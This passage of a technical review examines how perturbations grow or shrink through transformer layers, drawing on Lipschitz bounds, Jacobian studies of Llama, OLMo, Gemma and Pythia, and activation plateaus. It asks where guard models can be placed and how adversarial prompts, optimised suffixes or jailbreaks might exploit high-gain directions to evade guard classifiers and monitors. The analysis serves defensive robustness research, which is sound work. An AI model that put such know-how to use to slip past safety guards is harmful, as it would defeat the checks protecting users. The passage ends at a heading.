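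For example, if a hundred token vectors start with equal length and perpendicular to one another, their average cosine similarity rises from 0 to 0.39 after six layers and 0.98 after twelve. If each update is scaled by 1/√L, the average similarity stays at or below about 0.02 at any depth. The alignment matters for training because, at full collapse, the derivatives of the weights that determine where a token attends become zero.

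The role of normalisation is less settled. *Lambda-Skip Connections* (2024) recounts that Dong and colleagues conjectured it has no effect on rank collapse. *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) summarises later proofs that normalisation can slow the collapse when tokens attend to only some of the others, although the collapse is still exponential for attention with certain weights.

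Rank collapse makes the tokens within one text alike, but a perturbation of the prompt can survive it because two texts can collapse to two different vectors. Suppose attention averages a hundred tokens equally and an attacker has changed one of them. The common vector moves by a hundredth of the change. Taken over all hundred positions together, the perturbation still has a tenth of its original length, and further averaging does not reduce it. Noci and colleagues' simplified network is still linear with skip connections, so their formulas also apply to a perturbation. If the tokens start out perpendicular, a change to one token grows exactly as fast as the stream. If they already share a direction, the stream grows faster than the change, so the relative gain is below 1.

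### Order and chaos in transformers

Cowsik, Nebabu and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Dynamics of Signal Propagation Predict Trainability of Transformers*, combined attention, skip connections, normalisation and a nonlinear feed-forward part in one calculation. They assume that all tokens have the same squared length q and that every pair has the same dot product p, which reduces the effect of a layer to an update of two numbers. For tokens that are already nearly aligned, the angle exponent is

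λ_a = ln[(1 − p′/q′) / (1 − p/q)]

where p′ and q′ are the values after the layer. It plays the part of ln χ for two tokens of the same text. If it is negative, the tokens collapse onto one line. If it is positive, they move apart until every pair is separated by the same angle. Attention always pulls tokens together, and a feed-forward part with large enough weights pushes them apart. With one choice of update strength, tokens collapsed when the feed-forward weights had a scale σ_w below about 2 and spread out when it was 5.

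A different exponent, the gradient exponent λ_g, describes how a perturbation of the input grows. The sum of the squared singular values of the whole network's Jacobian scales as e^{λ_g L}, where L is the number of layers. In the fully connected network χ governs both kinds of growth, but Cowsik and colleagues found that in the transformer λ_g turns positive at smaller feed-forward weights than λ_a does. For weights between these two thresholds, tokens become more alike from layer to layer while the average perturbation grows, so similarity between tokens is a poor measure of the size of a perturbation. The thresholds came in the same order in simulations where tokens could attend only to earlier ones, as in language models.

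The calculation gives the skip connection a weight below 1 to keep the stream's length bounded. Standard transformers use a weight of 1, so the exact boundaries don't apply to them. In 16-layer transformers trained to classify photographs of food, the two exponents at the start of training closely predicted the final error, which was lowest when both were near zero.

### A baseline with no preferred layer

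None of these experiments tested a guard or an attack. They measured whether a network would train, and an average over random weights is enough for that. Choosing where to place a guard depends on differences between layers, and the theory contains few. Once the signal has settled in the fully connected network, every layer has the same χ. With normalisation, the growth per layer declines with depth, but it does so for both attacks and harmless variation, so they don't become easier or harder to tell apart as long as both are small.

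The theory is more useful as a baseline for measurements. Training changes the weights and therefore the Jacobians. If a perturbation grows much faster or slower in a layer of a trained model than the theory predicts for random weights, the difference is a sign of something the model has learned.

An average over directions can also hide the ones an attacker could exploit. Bachlechner and colleagues explain that χ is the mean squared singular value of a Jacobian. If a Jacobian has a hundred singular values, one of them 10 and the rest 0, the mean square is exactly 1, as on the edge of chaos. Yet the network multiplies a perturbation in one direction by ten and removes any perturbation orthogonal to it. Dynamical isometry is a stronger condition that requires every singular value to be close to 1. Bachlechner and colleagues show that the attention and normalisation layers of the original transformer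 cannot meet this condition for all inputs, and they found many singular values that were zero to machine precision in deep untrained transformers. Because an attacker can search for high-gain directions, limiting the gain they can find requires a bound on the worst case.

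## Attention layers: how large the worst-case growth can be

The largest gain a function can have over a stated set of inputs is its Lipschitz constant. If the constant is K, then any two inputs x and x′ in the set satisfy

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

and K is the smallest number for which this holds. However long an attacker searches for high-gain directions, the gain never exceeds K. The function tanh has a finite constant because its slope never exceeds 1. The exponential function doesn't, because its slope keeps rising.

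A global Lipschitz constant covers every possible input, while a local constant covers only infinitesimal changes to one input and equals the largest singular value of the Jacobian there. Over a ball of inputs, the Lipschitz constant is the largest local constant in the ball. Computing it exactly is intractable in general, even for plain networks. Researchers therefore either prove an upper bound, which may be far too high, or measure local constants at particular inputs, which may miss the worst input.

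### Why attention has no global constant

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that standard attention has no finite global constant. Their argument is easiest to follow when each token's vector is a single number. The output for token i is then a weighted average of all N tokens:

f_i = Σ_j P_ij x_j, with P_ij proportional to exp(a x_i x_j)

where the number a comes from the trained weights. If x_i is 0, every exponent is 0 and all tokens get the same weight. The derivative at that point is

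∂f_i/∂x_i = a Var(x) + 1/N

where Var(x) is the variance of the N numbers. When the other tokens are far apart, a slight change in x_i shifts the weight between very different values. Nothing limits how far apart they can be, so nothing limits the derivative.

Suppose there are three tokens, 0, R and −R, and a is 1. The derivative for the first token is (2R² + 1)/3, which is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. With R = 100, moving the first token from 0 to 0.001 moves its output from 0 to about 6.7. But the output is an average, so it can't exceed 100. Moving the token to 0.1 takes the output almost to 100, so the gain (the change in output divided by the change in input) is about 1,000. Moving it to 1 gives a gain of only about 100. The largest gains therefore apply only to very small shifts. Swapping a word changes that word's own vector a lot, although the shifts it causes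 in other tokens' vectors can be small.

Kim and colleagues also proposed L2 attention, which scores a pair of tokens by the negative squared distance between them instead of their dot product. In the example, the two outer tokens get weights proportional to exp(−R²), so they hardly count when they are far away. The variance under these weights stays below 0.47 for every R. For a whole layer, they proved a bound that grows with the number of tokens N as √N log N but does not depend on the size of the token vectors. The proof requires the layer to use the same matrix for queries and keys, the two projections it compares to compute the weights. With two different matrices, L2 attention can also lack a finite constant.

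Large language models still use dot-product attention, which has no global Lipschitz constant, but this matters less in a trained model. Normalisation keeps the vectors that enter attention within a radius that depends only on the trained parameters, as Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024) explain in *How Smooth Is Attention?*. A model also has only finitely many possible inputs, as Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025) note in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*. However, normalisation can itself amplify perturbations. It divides by the spread of the vector's entries, so its derivative grows without limit as that spread approaches zero. Implementations add a small constant to the divisor, which bounds the derivative, but the bound is still large.

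### How the worst case grows with prompt length

For n tokens whose vectors have length at most r, Castin and colleagues proved that the Lipschitz constant of one attention head is at most

√3 ‖V‖ √(‖A‖² r⁴ (4n + 1) + n)

Here V is the matrix that transforms the tokens before the head averages them, A is the matrix that computes the attention scores, and ‖·‖ is the largest singular value. For fixed r, the bound grows as √n. In models that generate text from left to right, n + 1 replaces 4n + 1 in the bound, which at most halves the bound and leaves the √n growth unchanged.

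Castin and colleagues also showed that some inputs reach this growth rate when V is the identity matrix, with a constant of at least √(n − 1)/2. This holds up to a length that depends on r and A. For trained versions of two older language models, BERT and GPT-2, that length is above 10^86 tokens according to the formula.

A perturbation can grow by a factor of √n when every token puts all its attention on the same token. If that token changes by δ and V is the identity, all n outputs change by δ, and the combined change has length √n δ. The growth comes from attention copying the change to more positions, so a probe that reads only the last token would measure no growth. When all n tokens are identical, however, the local constant is 1 for any n.

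Castin and colleagues then measured local constants on real text. They fed passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and from news articles into BERT and GPT-2, with ten passages for every even length from 2 to 100 tokens. The constants grew roughly as n^(1/4), except in pretrained GPT-2, where growth could exceed √n. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which holds r fixed, because in that model longer passages apparently also had larger vectors after normalisation. They concluded that growth on real data is at least n^(1/4).

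| Growth rate | Factor from 100 to 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| √n, the worst case for fixed r | 10 |
| n^(1/4), close to most measurements | 3.2 |

The first figure depends on inputs that may not correspond to any text. To reach √n, Castin and colleagues wrote one vector and n − 1 copies of a different vector directly into the attention layer. They did not look for a prompt that produces such vectors. The second figure extrapolates to prompts a hundred times longer than any in the measurements.

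The √n rate still matters for the design of an early guard, because the error the guard can safely leave depends on the gain of the layers after it. If the worst-case gain of one attention layer rises tenfold, a guarantee that relies on this bound allows only a tenth of the error. A tolerance set on short prompts therefore doesn't carry over to long ones.

Attacks on long prompts do not necessarily succeed more often. The local constant measures growth along the single most sensitive direction, taken over all tokens at once, and changing a word may move the input in a different direction. Extra text can also dilute a change, for example when attention averages many tokens equally.

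### Why multiplying over depth says little

The Lipschitz constant of two layers in sequence is at most the product of their constants. For a block with a skip connection, the constant is at most 1 plus that of the update. If each update has a constant of at most 2, each block has a constant of at most 3, and 32 such blocks in sequence have a constant of at most 3³², or about 2 × 10¹⁵. Within that bound, a perturbation of one billionth could grow to almost two million.

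A real network approaches this bound only if the worst directions of successive blocks line up, and whether they do in trained language models has to be measured. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) reviews a calculation for plain networks without skip connections. If the principal directions of successive layers are independent, and one singular value dominates in every layer, the estimated growth falls by a factor of π for each pair of neighbouring layers. With 32 layers and a largest singular value of 3 in each, it falls from 2 × 10¹⁵ to about 0.7. This figure doesn't apply to a transformer, because the real directions aren't independent and skip connections pass a perturbation on regardless of what the update does. But the calculation shows that an assumption about alignment can change the answer by fifteen orders of magnitude.

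Product bounds are also a poor guide to where a guard should go, because they rank layers by how many blocks remain. With a bound of 3 per block, the combined bound for the remaining blocks is 2 × 10¹⁵ at the input, 43 million halfway through and 3 before the last block. Early layers therefore appear to be by far the most dangerous place for a leftover error in any network whose blocks each have a bound above 1, even one that shrinks every perturbation that occurs in ordinary use.

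### Tighter bounds for a given input

A bound can be tighter if it uses the attention weights that the model actually computes for an input. Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, proved that the local constant of a head is at most

‖V‖ (‖P‖ + 2 ‖X‖² ‖A‖ max_i ‖M(P_i)‖)

where X contains the token vectors, P the attention weights, and P_i the weights that token i assigns. M(P_i) is the Jacobian of the softmax, the function that turns scores into weights, so it measures how readily the weights shift when the scores change.

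The largest singular value of the softmax Jacobian is 0.5 when a token divides its attention equally between two others. It drops to about 0.02 if the division is 99 to 1, and to 0.01 if the token spreads its attention evenly over a hundred others. Attention is thus most sensitive when two tokens each receive about half the weight. An attacker would gain most from a small change in such cases, and a bound based only on the size of the vectors can't identify them.

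The new bound can grow linearly with n, which is worse than √n, but it was tighter than earlier bounds in an image transformer with 196 tokens. Yudin and colleagues also turned it into a training penalty that discourages ties in attention. On CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes, the penalty raised accuracy under one attack from 13.1 to 18.9 percent and lowered accuracy on clean images from 91.1 to 88.8 percent. Under a stronger suite of attacks, accuracy rose only from 2.1 to 3.6 percent. The penalty did reduce the largest singular value of the whole model's Jacobian, so a model with a lower local constant can evidently still be very vulnerable to attacks.

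### Transformers trained under an enforced bound

A developer can limit a model's Lipschitz constant during training instead of estimating it afterwards. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues did this for language models with up to 145 million parameters in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025). They limited the singular values of the weight matrices after every training step. They also removed normalisation and scaled the attention scores down more than usual. This scaling gives attention a constant of 1 as long as its inputs stay small.

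They also changed the skip connection. In a model with N layers, each layer returns

((N − 1)/N) x + (1/N) block(x)

so a block with a constant of 1 leaves the total at 1. Even if each of 32 blocks had a constant of 3, the total would be about 7, compared with 2 × 10¹⁵ for the ordinary sum. The difficulty is that the attention bound depends on the size of the vectors. Newhouse and colleagues couldn't get high accuracy without letting the weights, and with them the possible size of the vectors, grow. The bound then multiplied from layer to layer again.

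The table shows how often the 145-million-parameter models predicted the next token of internet text correctly.

| Enforced bound | Accuracy (percent) | Training tokens (billions) | Largest activation observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (standard model) | 39.4 | 0.7 | 148,480 |
| 10 | 21.2 | 0.7 | 14 |
| 10^110 | 36.5 | 0.7 | 292 |
| 10^264 | 39.5 | 2.8 | 160 |

A bound of 10 reduced accuracy by almost half. Matching the standard model's accuracy took four times as much training text and a bound of 10^264, which is too large to give a useful guarantee. The activations in that model were still about a thousand times smaller than in the standard one, so it operates very far from its worst case. Its true constant may be much lower than that bound, but certifying a lower value would require a proof.

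On a much easier task, predicting Shakespeare's text, a small transformer reached 60 percent accuracy with a bound below 2. Its loss was lower than a published baseline's, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been well tuned. They tested robustness to attack only on a small image classifier without attention. With a bound of 15, the classifier lost accuracy more slowly under attack than a network with the same accuracy on clean images and a bound of about 7,600.

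These bounds can't be compared directly with those of Castin and colleagues, because Newhouse and colleagues measure a perturbation by the largest shift at any single token, so copying it to many positions does not count as growth. If a perturbation is measured by its combined length over all positions, the choice of a bound for attention depends on the number of tokens in the prompt. Castin and colleagues warn that scaling attention down enough to cover every possible prompt length would make it much less expressive on short texts. They consider the approach more promising for image transformers, where the number of tokens is fixed.

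Image classifiers with a guaranteed Lipschitz constant have become much larger. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained networks with one to two billion parameters and a constant of at most 1. At one perturbation size, they raised the share of ImageNet images with a certified correct label by up to 8 percent over earlier networks of this kind. Their networks mix information between parts of the image by shifting features sideways instead of using attention, so they are only weak evidence that a language model with a guaranteed constant could be made as large.

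### What a certificate would cover in text

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to some size can change a classifier's decision. Luo and colleagues give the standard formula. If the highest score exceeds the next by a margin m, and the classifier has a Lipschitz constant of K, the decision stays the same for every perturbation shorter than

m / (√2 K)

Suppose a guard model labels a prompt unsafe with a margin of 4, and K is 10. The certified radius in embedding space is then 0.28. If replacing any token moves its embedding by at least 1, the certificate does not cover even one replacement. With K = 2.5, the radius is 1.13, which covers one replacement at distance 1 but not two, because their combined distance is 1.41. With K = 10^264, as in the most accurate constrained model, the radius would be effectively zero.

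Word insertions are even harder to cover because the two inputs no longer line up token by token. For text, Luo and colleagues recommend Levenshtein distance, the minimum number of character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one string into another. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, trained convolutional classifiers with a constant of 1 in this distance. They could certify a correct label for 38.8 percent of the news articles in one dataset against one character edit, and for 13.9 percent against two. These classifiers contain no attention layers, and adding a suffix takes far more than two edits.

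Neither distance measures how much the meaning changes. "The alarm is now active" and "The alarm is not active" differ by one letter. If the correct label depends on whether the alarm is active, a classifier that must give both sentences the same label will get one wrong. A paraphrase can change nearly every character and keep the meaning.

A certificate also protects whatever decision the classifier has made, right or wrong. If a guard model labels a jailbreak safe, a large certified radius means it will label every nearby version safe too. Certificates can therefore help against small edits to prompts the guard already classifies correctly, such as typos added to a harmful request, but they can't help it recognise a harmful request whose original wording it misclassifies.

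## Trained language models: growth measured layer by layer

In 2026, several groups measured whether successive layers of a trained model stretch the same directions, which upper bounds can't show. They did this by computing Jacobians while the models processed text. In May, Fernando and Guitchounts published exact Jacobians for every layer of three open models: Llama 3.1 8B, Google's Gemma 4 E4B, and OLMo 3 7B from the Allen Institute for AI. For OLMo, they also used copies saved during training, including one with the initial random weights.

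Each Jacobian covers only the last token of one of 1,000 Wikipedia passages, so the results leave out any effect that attention would spread to other tokens.

### Three groups of layers in Llama

Fernando and Guitchounts divide Llama's 32 layers into three groups, partly by condition number (a matrix's largest singular value divided by its smallest). The condition number is about a million in layers 0–4, between 100 and 1,000 in layers 5–19, and between 100,000 and a million in layers 20–31.

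They also count expanding modes, which are those whose eigenvalue has an absolute value above 1. An eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix multiplies a vector whose direction it leaves unchanged. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair describes a plane in which the matrix rotates and scales vectors. In Llama's middle layers, the share of expanding modes drops to between 17 and 30 percent.

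Neither measure shows that perturbations grow in the early and late layers and stay level in between. The condition number describes how unevenly a layer stretches its input, not how much. A layer whose singular values run from 2 down to 0.002 has a condition number of 1,000, and one whose values run from 2 down to 0.000002 has a condition number of a million, but the largest gain is 2 in both. Similarly, the trained models' largest singular values are fairly stable through the middle and late layers, while the smallest ones collapse at both ends of the network. The late layers therefore differ from the middle ones mainly in how close they come to erasing some directions.

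About 98 percent of the eigenvalues come in complex pairs, compared with about 99 percent for a matrix of this size filled with independent random numbers. The figure alone is therefore not evidence of anything the models learned, though Fernando and Guitchounts interpret it as a sign that the models move information around by rotation.

### Growth that eigenvalues miss

Counting expanding modes can mislead because most of these Jacobians are far from normal. A normal matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors, and its singular values are the absolute values of its eigenvalues, so if those are all below 1, every perturbation shrinks. A non-normal matrix can stretch a vector even when all its eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value. For example, the matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0.5) has both eigenvalues equal to 0.5, but it turns the vector (0, 1) into (2, 0.5), which is about twice as long.

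Applying the same matrix repeatedly changes the length from 1 to 2.06, 2.02, 1.51, 1.00 and 0.63, and eventually shrinks it towards zero, as the eigenvalues predict. But a transformer applies each layer once before moving to a different one, so the growth in the first step matters more than the effect of many repetitions.

One measure of non-normality is the Henrici departure,

δ = √(1 − Σ|λ_i|² / Σσ_i²)

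where the λ_i are the eigenvalues and the σ_i the singular values. It is 0 for a normal matrix and 0.94 for the example. In Llama it falls from 0.91 in the early layers to 0.47 in the late ones. A second measure, self-alignment, compares the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most with the 64 directions in which they come out. It would be 1 if the two sets spanned the same space and about 0.016 by chance. It rises from 0.04 in layer 2 to 0.70 in layer 29.

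An early layer thus changes the direction of a perturbation that it stretches strongly, whereas a late layer tends to preserve the direction. A probe that measures one fixed direction could therefore track a perturbation more easily through the late layers. Much of the difference comes from the skip connection, which passes the perturbation on without changing its direction and makes up more of the total in late layers. The updates added to the skip connection remain strongly non-normal at every depth.

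Training increases the turning. In OLMo, it lowered average self-alignment from 0.95 to 0.65 in the middle layers and from 0.98 to 0.86 in the late ones.

### From one layer to the whole stack

To see what the layers do together, Farid used finite-time Lyapunov exponents. A Lyapunov exponent is the average rate, on a logarithmic scale, at which neighbouring paths of a system separate. The original definition takes the limit of infinitely many steps. A transformer has a fixed number of layers L, so Farid used

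Λ = (1/L) log σ_max

where σ_max is the largest singular value of the Jacobian of the whole stack. For comparison, Farid also measured the largest relative gain of each layer by itself. The ratio between the logarithm of the stack's largest gain and the sum of the logarithms of the single layers' largest gains is the coherence. It would be 1 if every layer handed its most stretched direction to the next layer in just the direction that layer stretches most.

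Farid took these measurements in saved copies of two small models, Pythia-70M with six layers and Pythia-160M with twelve.

| | Pythia-70M, untrained | Pythia-70M, trained | Pythia-160M, untrained | Pythia-160M, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log relative gain of a layer (mean) | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent Λ of the whole stack | 0.87 | about 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Coherence | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

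In Pythia-160M, a typical layer's largest relative gain rose from about 1.8 to 8.8 during training. If the most stretched directions had lined up perfectly from layer to layer, the gain of the whole stack would have risen from about 30,000 to tens of trillions. The actual gain rose from about 220 to about 1,050. Training made individual layers much more sensitive but the whole model only moderately more sensitive. A bound that multiplies the layers' largest gains would overstate the growth in the trained model by a factor of tens of billions.

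In Pythia-70M, the exponent of the whole stack had nearly reached its final value after 3 percent of training, but the gains of single layers were still rising at the last checkpoint. Before training, these gains declined with depth in both models, as the calculation for random weights with normalisation predicts.

The models are small, and the figures are averages over eight prompts of 16 tokens each. Farid estimated the gains with ten steps of an iterative method that can only approach the largest singular value from below. However, the Jacobians do include the effect of one token on another through attention.

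Fernando and Guitchounts also found little alignment in larger models. They compared the 64 main output directions of each layer with the 64 main input directions of the next. The average overlap in Llama was 0.016, the value expected by chance. In OLMo it rose from 0.016 to 0.032 during training. This rise and Farid's falling coherence can both hold, because coherence can fall when the single layers' gains rise faster than the alignment between them.

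It is less clear whether low alignment is general. Fernando and Guitchounts cite Aubry and colleagues (2025), who found alignment across more than 30 models but looked only at the layers' updates, without the skip connection. Models with more alignment scored higher on benchmarks. In trained OLMo, the updates overlap more than the full Jacobians do, with values between 0.09 and 0.15 in layers 6 to 14, but Llama shows no such peak.

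### Most of the gain goes to a few directions

Poorly aligned layers can still amplify a few directions much more than the rest when combined. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied Llama's layer Jacobians together and computed the product's effective rank, an entropy-based count of the directions that share its squared gain. The effective rank is about 436 for the last layer alone but 6.7 for all 32 layers, and it is 5.9 for Gemma's 42 layers. In OLMo, the value for the whole stack was about 326 before training and 42 after, so the concentration is largely learned.

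The calculation kept only the 512 strongest directions for Llama and for OLMo's products, so 436 and 326 are close to the highest values it could return. The effective rank of untrained OLMo's last layer, computed in full, was about 4,006. The true drops may therefore be larger than the measured ones.

Fernando and Guitchounts conclude that only about seven of Llama's 4,096 input directions "survive end-to-end". An effective rank can't show this, because it can fall even when no direction shrinks. Suppose a model multiplies one direction by 1.2 in every layer and leaves the other 4,095 unchanged. After 32 layers, the first direction has a gain of 342 and accounts for 97 percent of the total squared gain, so the effective rank has fallen from almost 4,096 to 1.5.

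Measurements on a full prompt show the same pattern, but weaker. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (*Numerical Instability and Chaos*, 2026) computed the singular values from the embeddings to the final state of Llama 3.1 8B for the prompt "The capital of France is". The largest was 615, the second 387 and the fiftieth 31. The fiftieth direction has a squared gain about 1/390 of the first's, so it adds little to the effective rank, but it still enlarges a perturbation 31-fold. An attacker who had to avoid the first 49 directions could shift the final state just as far with a perturbation about 20 times as large as one along the first direction.

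The concentration helps explain why random noise is a poor stand-in for an attack. If seven directions shared all the squared gain equally, a perturbation along one of them would grow about √(4,096/7) ≈ 24 times as much as a typical random one. With 436 directions, the factor would be only about 3.

### Where the concentration comes from

Fernando and Guitchounts traced the concentration to non-normality by removing the non-normal part of each layer's average Jacobian. They first rewrote the Jacobian in Schur form, a triangular matrix with the eigenvalues on the diagonal and the non-normal part above it. In the two-by-two example, the non-normal part is the 2. Setting it to 0 leaves both eigenvalues at 0.5, but lowers the largest gain from 2.1 to 0.5 and raises the effective rank from 1.02 to 2.

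They then scaled the non-normal part up or down in every layer and multiplied the layers back together. The table gives the effective rank of the whole stack. The unmodified values differ slightly from the ones above because they come from a separate calculation.

| Model | Non-normal part removed | Unmodified | Non-normal part doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.4 | 7.1 | 2.5 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 314 | 55.5 | 12.4 |
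| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.3 | 5.9 | 1.6 |

Restoring the non-normal part also raised the overall size of the product by several orders of magnitude, which means much of the growth depends on it. When random numbers of the same total size replaced the non-normal part in Llama, the effective rank rose to 216 instead of staying near 7. The scaling had little effect on untrained OLMo. Together, these results suggest that the particular arrangement of the non-normal part matters and that training produced it.

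The experiment altered a product of matrices, though, rather than a working language model. Nobody ran Llama without its non-normal part, so it remains unknown how much the model's answers depend on that part.

### What an average Jacobian can hide

The test also used the mean of 1,000 Jacobians for each layer, and a mean can behave unlike any of the matrices averaged. Suppose a layer multiplies two perpendicular directions by 2 and 1 for half of all texts, and by 2 and −1 for the other half. Each Jacobian has an effective rank of 1.6, but the second direction cancels out in the mean, which has an effective rank of 1. Averaging can also raise the rank. If the layer multiplies the two directions by 2 and 0 for half of the texts and by 0 and 2 for the rest, each Jacobian has a rank of 1 and the mean has a rank of 2.

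Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, computed 768 Jacobians from a middle layer to the last layer for each of four language models, using prompts that ranged from computer code to recipes. The singular values of the mean Jacobian differed markedly from those of the individual Jacobians.

An average gives more weight to directions that the model treats alike in many contexts, so the seven or so directions in Llama may be the ones that many texts share. Any particular text could have strong directions of its own. This matters for security because a guard that watches a fixed set of directions can only use the shared ones, whereas an attacker needs a high gain on just one prompt.

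### Attention, feed-forward part and normalisation

In their July study of the separate components, Jaca and colleagues measured perturbation growth both on average and in the worst case. On average, the feed-forward part enlarges random perturbations of its input in all but the first few layers, and most strongly near the end of the network. But the small perturbations they followed through the whole model grew fastest in the first few layers.

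Normalisation is a likely explanation, as it is in networks with random weights. If it divides a residual stream with a large norm by 10 and the feed-forward part then triples the scaled-down perturbation, the update adds a change only 0.3 times as large as the perturbation already in the stream. The components' own gains therefore don't reliably indicate the layer at which a perturbation grows.

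If a disturbance left the attention weights unchanged, each token would shift by at most the largest incoming shift times a constant set by the trained matrices. Changes in the weights can add to this shift by an amount that depends on the prompt. They would add nothing if each token put all its attention on a single other token. Jaca and colleagues measured the spread of attention on a scale from 0 (all on one token) to 1 (evenly split) and found values between 0.4 and 0.8, so the weights could still change throughout the model.

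The largest gain of an attention layer rose roughly with the square root of the number of tokens. This is the worst-case rate that Castin and colleagues proved, and is faster than the fourth-root growth they found in most of their measurements on older models. The component analysis gave similar results in a second model, Phi-4-mini.

When Jaca and colleagues let each token attend only to itself, a perturbation of the prompt could not reach the answer. Most attacks on a prompt depend on the model carrying the effect of the altered tokens to the position where it writes its answer, so the single-token Jacobians of Fernando and Guitchounts do not measure the transfer these attacks rely on.

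### When rounding takes over

All these gains assume that the computer can represent the perturbation accurately. In an April paper, Islam and colleagues perturbed the embeddings of Llama 3.1 8B along strong directions (those with large singular values), weak directions and random ones. They used 32-bit numbers, which hold about seven significant digits. A perturbation of size 0.1 grew more along the strong directions, as the Jacobian predicts. At a size of 10^-10, too small for the computer to represent accurately, the direction hardly mattered.

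A change this small either disappears when the computer rounds the numbers or alters the last digit of some of them. In the second case, the layers carry forward a rounding error that has little to do with the original direction, and the measured gain can be far too large. If the final state shifts by 10^-5, dividing by 10^-10 gives a gain of 100,000, even though the true gain in that experiment could not exceed 615.

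The results were correspondingly erratic. When Islam and colleagues increased a perturbation in tiny steps, at least half the steps had no effect on the final state, but the average change divided by the step size was in the millions. Perturbations had to reach about 10^-10 to have any effect, and this threshold varied only about threefold between the strongest and weakest directions. Averaging over a hundred runs with a little added noise removed most of the error. Along the strongest direction, the estimate fell from above 900 to about 600, close to the true value of 615.

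Jaca and colleagues used coarser 16-bit numbers, so rounding prevented them from tracking perturbations smaller than about 0.0005. Growth rates measured from extremely small perturbations may therefore reflect rounding error rather than the model's behavior.

Replacing a word moves an embedding by far more than 10^-10, so rounding does not make direction irrelevant in real attacks. Rounding can change the output when the two most likely next tokens have nearly equal scores. Islam and colleagues constructed such a case and tested a fine grid of perturbations no larger than about 10^-8. The most likely token differed between neighbouring grid points about 16 percent of the time. A guard model whose score is almost exactly at its threshold could similarly give different verdicts on different hardware, but an attacker who can only enter text has little control over this.

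### Could a guard watch the high-gain directions?

Because gain is concentrated in a handful of directions, a detector could perhaps save compute by monitoring the residual stream only along those. This would work only if attacks moved the state along those directions more than ordinary text does, and none of these studies shows that they do. Fernando and Guitchounts used only Wikipedia passages. Islam and colleagues included AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, but measured only sensitivity to rounding. That sensitivity was lower for the harmful requests than for ordinary questions in Llama but higher in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where they used only ten prompts of each kind. They leave any connection with adversarial attacks to later work, and Farid leaves open whether coherence predicts robustness.

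There is also reason to doubt that jailbreaks depend on high gain, because a person who can rewrite a whole prompt, with no limit on the size of the change, can cause a large shift along a direction of modest gain. Optimised suffixes are more likely to depend on high gain, because the search for them uses derivatives and so tends to find changes with a strong effect. A direct test would compare successful jailbreaks with harmless rewrites that change the prompt by a similar amount, and measure how much of each shift lies along the high-gain directions. Removing that part of a jailbreak's shift would then show whether the jailbreak needs it.

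Even if attacks did use these directions, ordinary variation along them would grow too. The directions could also be hard to find with the usual method, which looks for directions along which the internal states vary most. Ostrow and colleagues proved that a direction with a high and consistent gain can account for almost all of that variation or almost none of it.

Individual entries of the residual stream don't offer a simple alternative either. Fernando and Guitchounts sorted the entries into groups that tend to rise and fall together, and tested whether layers amplify entries that connect several groups more than they amplify other entries. In trained OLMo, 24 of 32 layers did, though the differences were moderate. In Gemma, 13 of 42 layers amplified the connecting entries less and only four amplified them more, so a list of entries to watch would at least have to be specific to the model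 and the layer.

High-gain directions matter more for a corrector at the embeddings, but its designer would not need to identify them. Training the corrector on the error that remains in a late layer, as Liao and colleagues did for images, automatically accounts for the gains. In a language model, that error would have to be computed over the whole prompt to include what attention carries between tokens.

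## Trained language models: perturbations that later layers shrink

Researchers study changes too large for a Jacobian to describe by replacing an internal state with a slightly different vector, running the remaining layers and comparing the output with that of the original run. In trained models, the output often hardly changes while the perturbation is small, then jumps once the perturbation passes a certain size.

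### Flat regions with sharp edges

Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, rotated the last token's state near the start of GPT-2 small in a random direction without changing its length. The model's next-token probabilities barely changed until the angle reached about 40 degrees. When they started from a random vector with the same statistics as real states, the probabilities began to change immediately. They call the flat stretch around a real state an activation plateau.

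In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved the last token's state after the first layer from its value for one prompt, A, towards its value for another, B. They replaced A with A + α(B − A) for 50 values of α between 0 and 1. When the prompts were "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in", the final state stayed near its starting value, jumped at about the halfway point and levelled off again. When the prompts were two sentences ending in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the final state changed at a nearly steady rate. Janiak and colleagues suggest that similar prompts share one stable region, while dissimilar prompts lie in different ones.

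Training produces the regions. Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, untrained models responded at an almost steady rate. The jump became sharper with more training and in larger models. The theory of random networks therefore does not predict these plateaus. Janiak and colleagues mention Gemma as an exception, although later work found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B.

In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) looked for the layers that cause the plateaus in GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more and sharpened the boundary between them, so the number of layers between the perturbation and the measurement mattered most. The plateaus disappeared when they held the feed-forward outputs constant, but holding the attention outputs constant had little effect. A version of the model without normalisation had almost the same plateaus. The overall size of the feed-forward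 Jacobians, computed at each step between the two states, spiked at the boundary. A gain measured at one state can therefore be far too low for a perturbation that reaches the boundary.

A flat curve doesn't prove that the perturbation shrinks. Suppose a change of length 0.5 shifts the final state by 1, and a change of length 5 shifts it by 100. The start of the curve looks flat next to the jump to 100, but the small change has still doubled in length.

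### Directions that leave the plateau first

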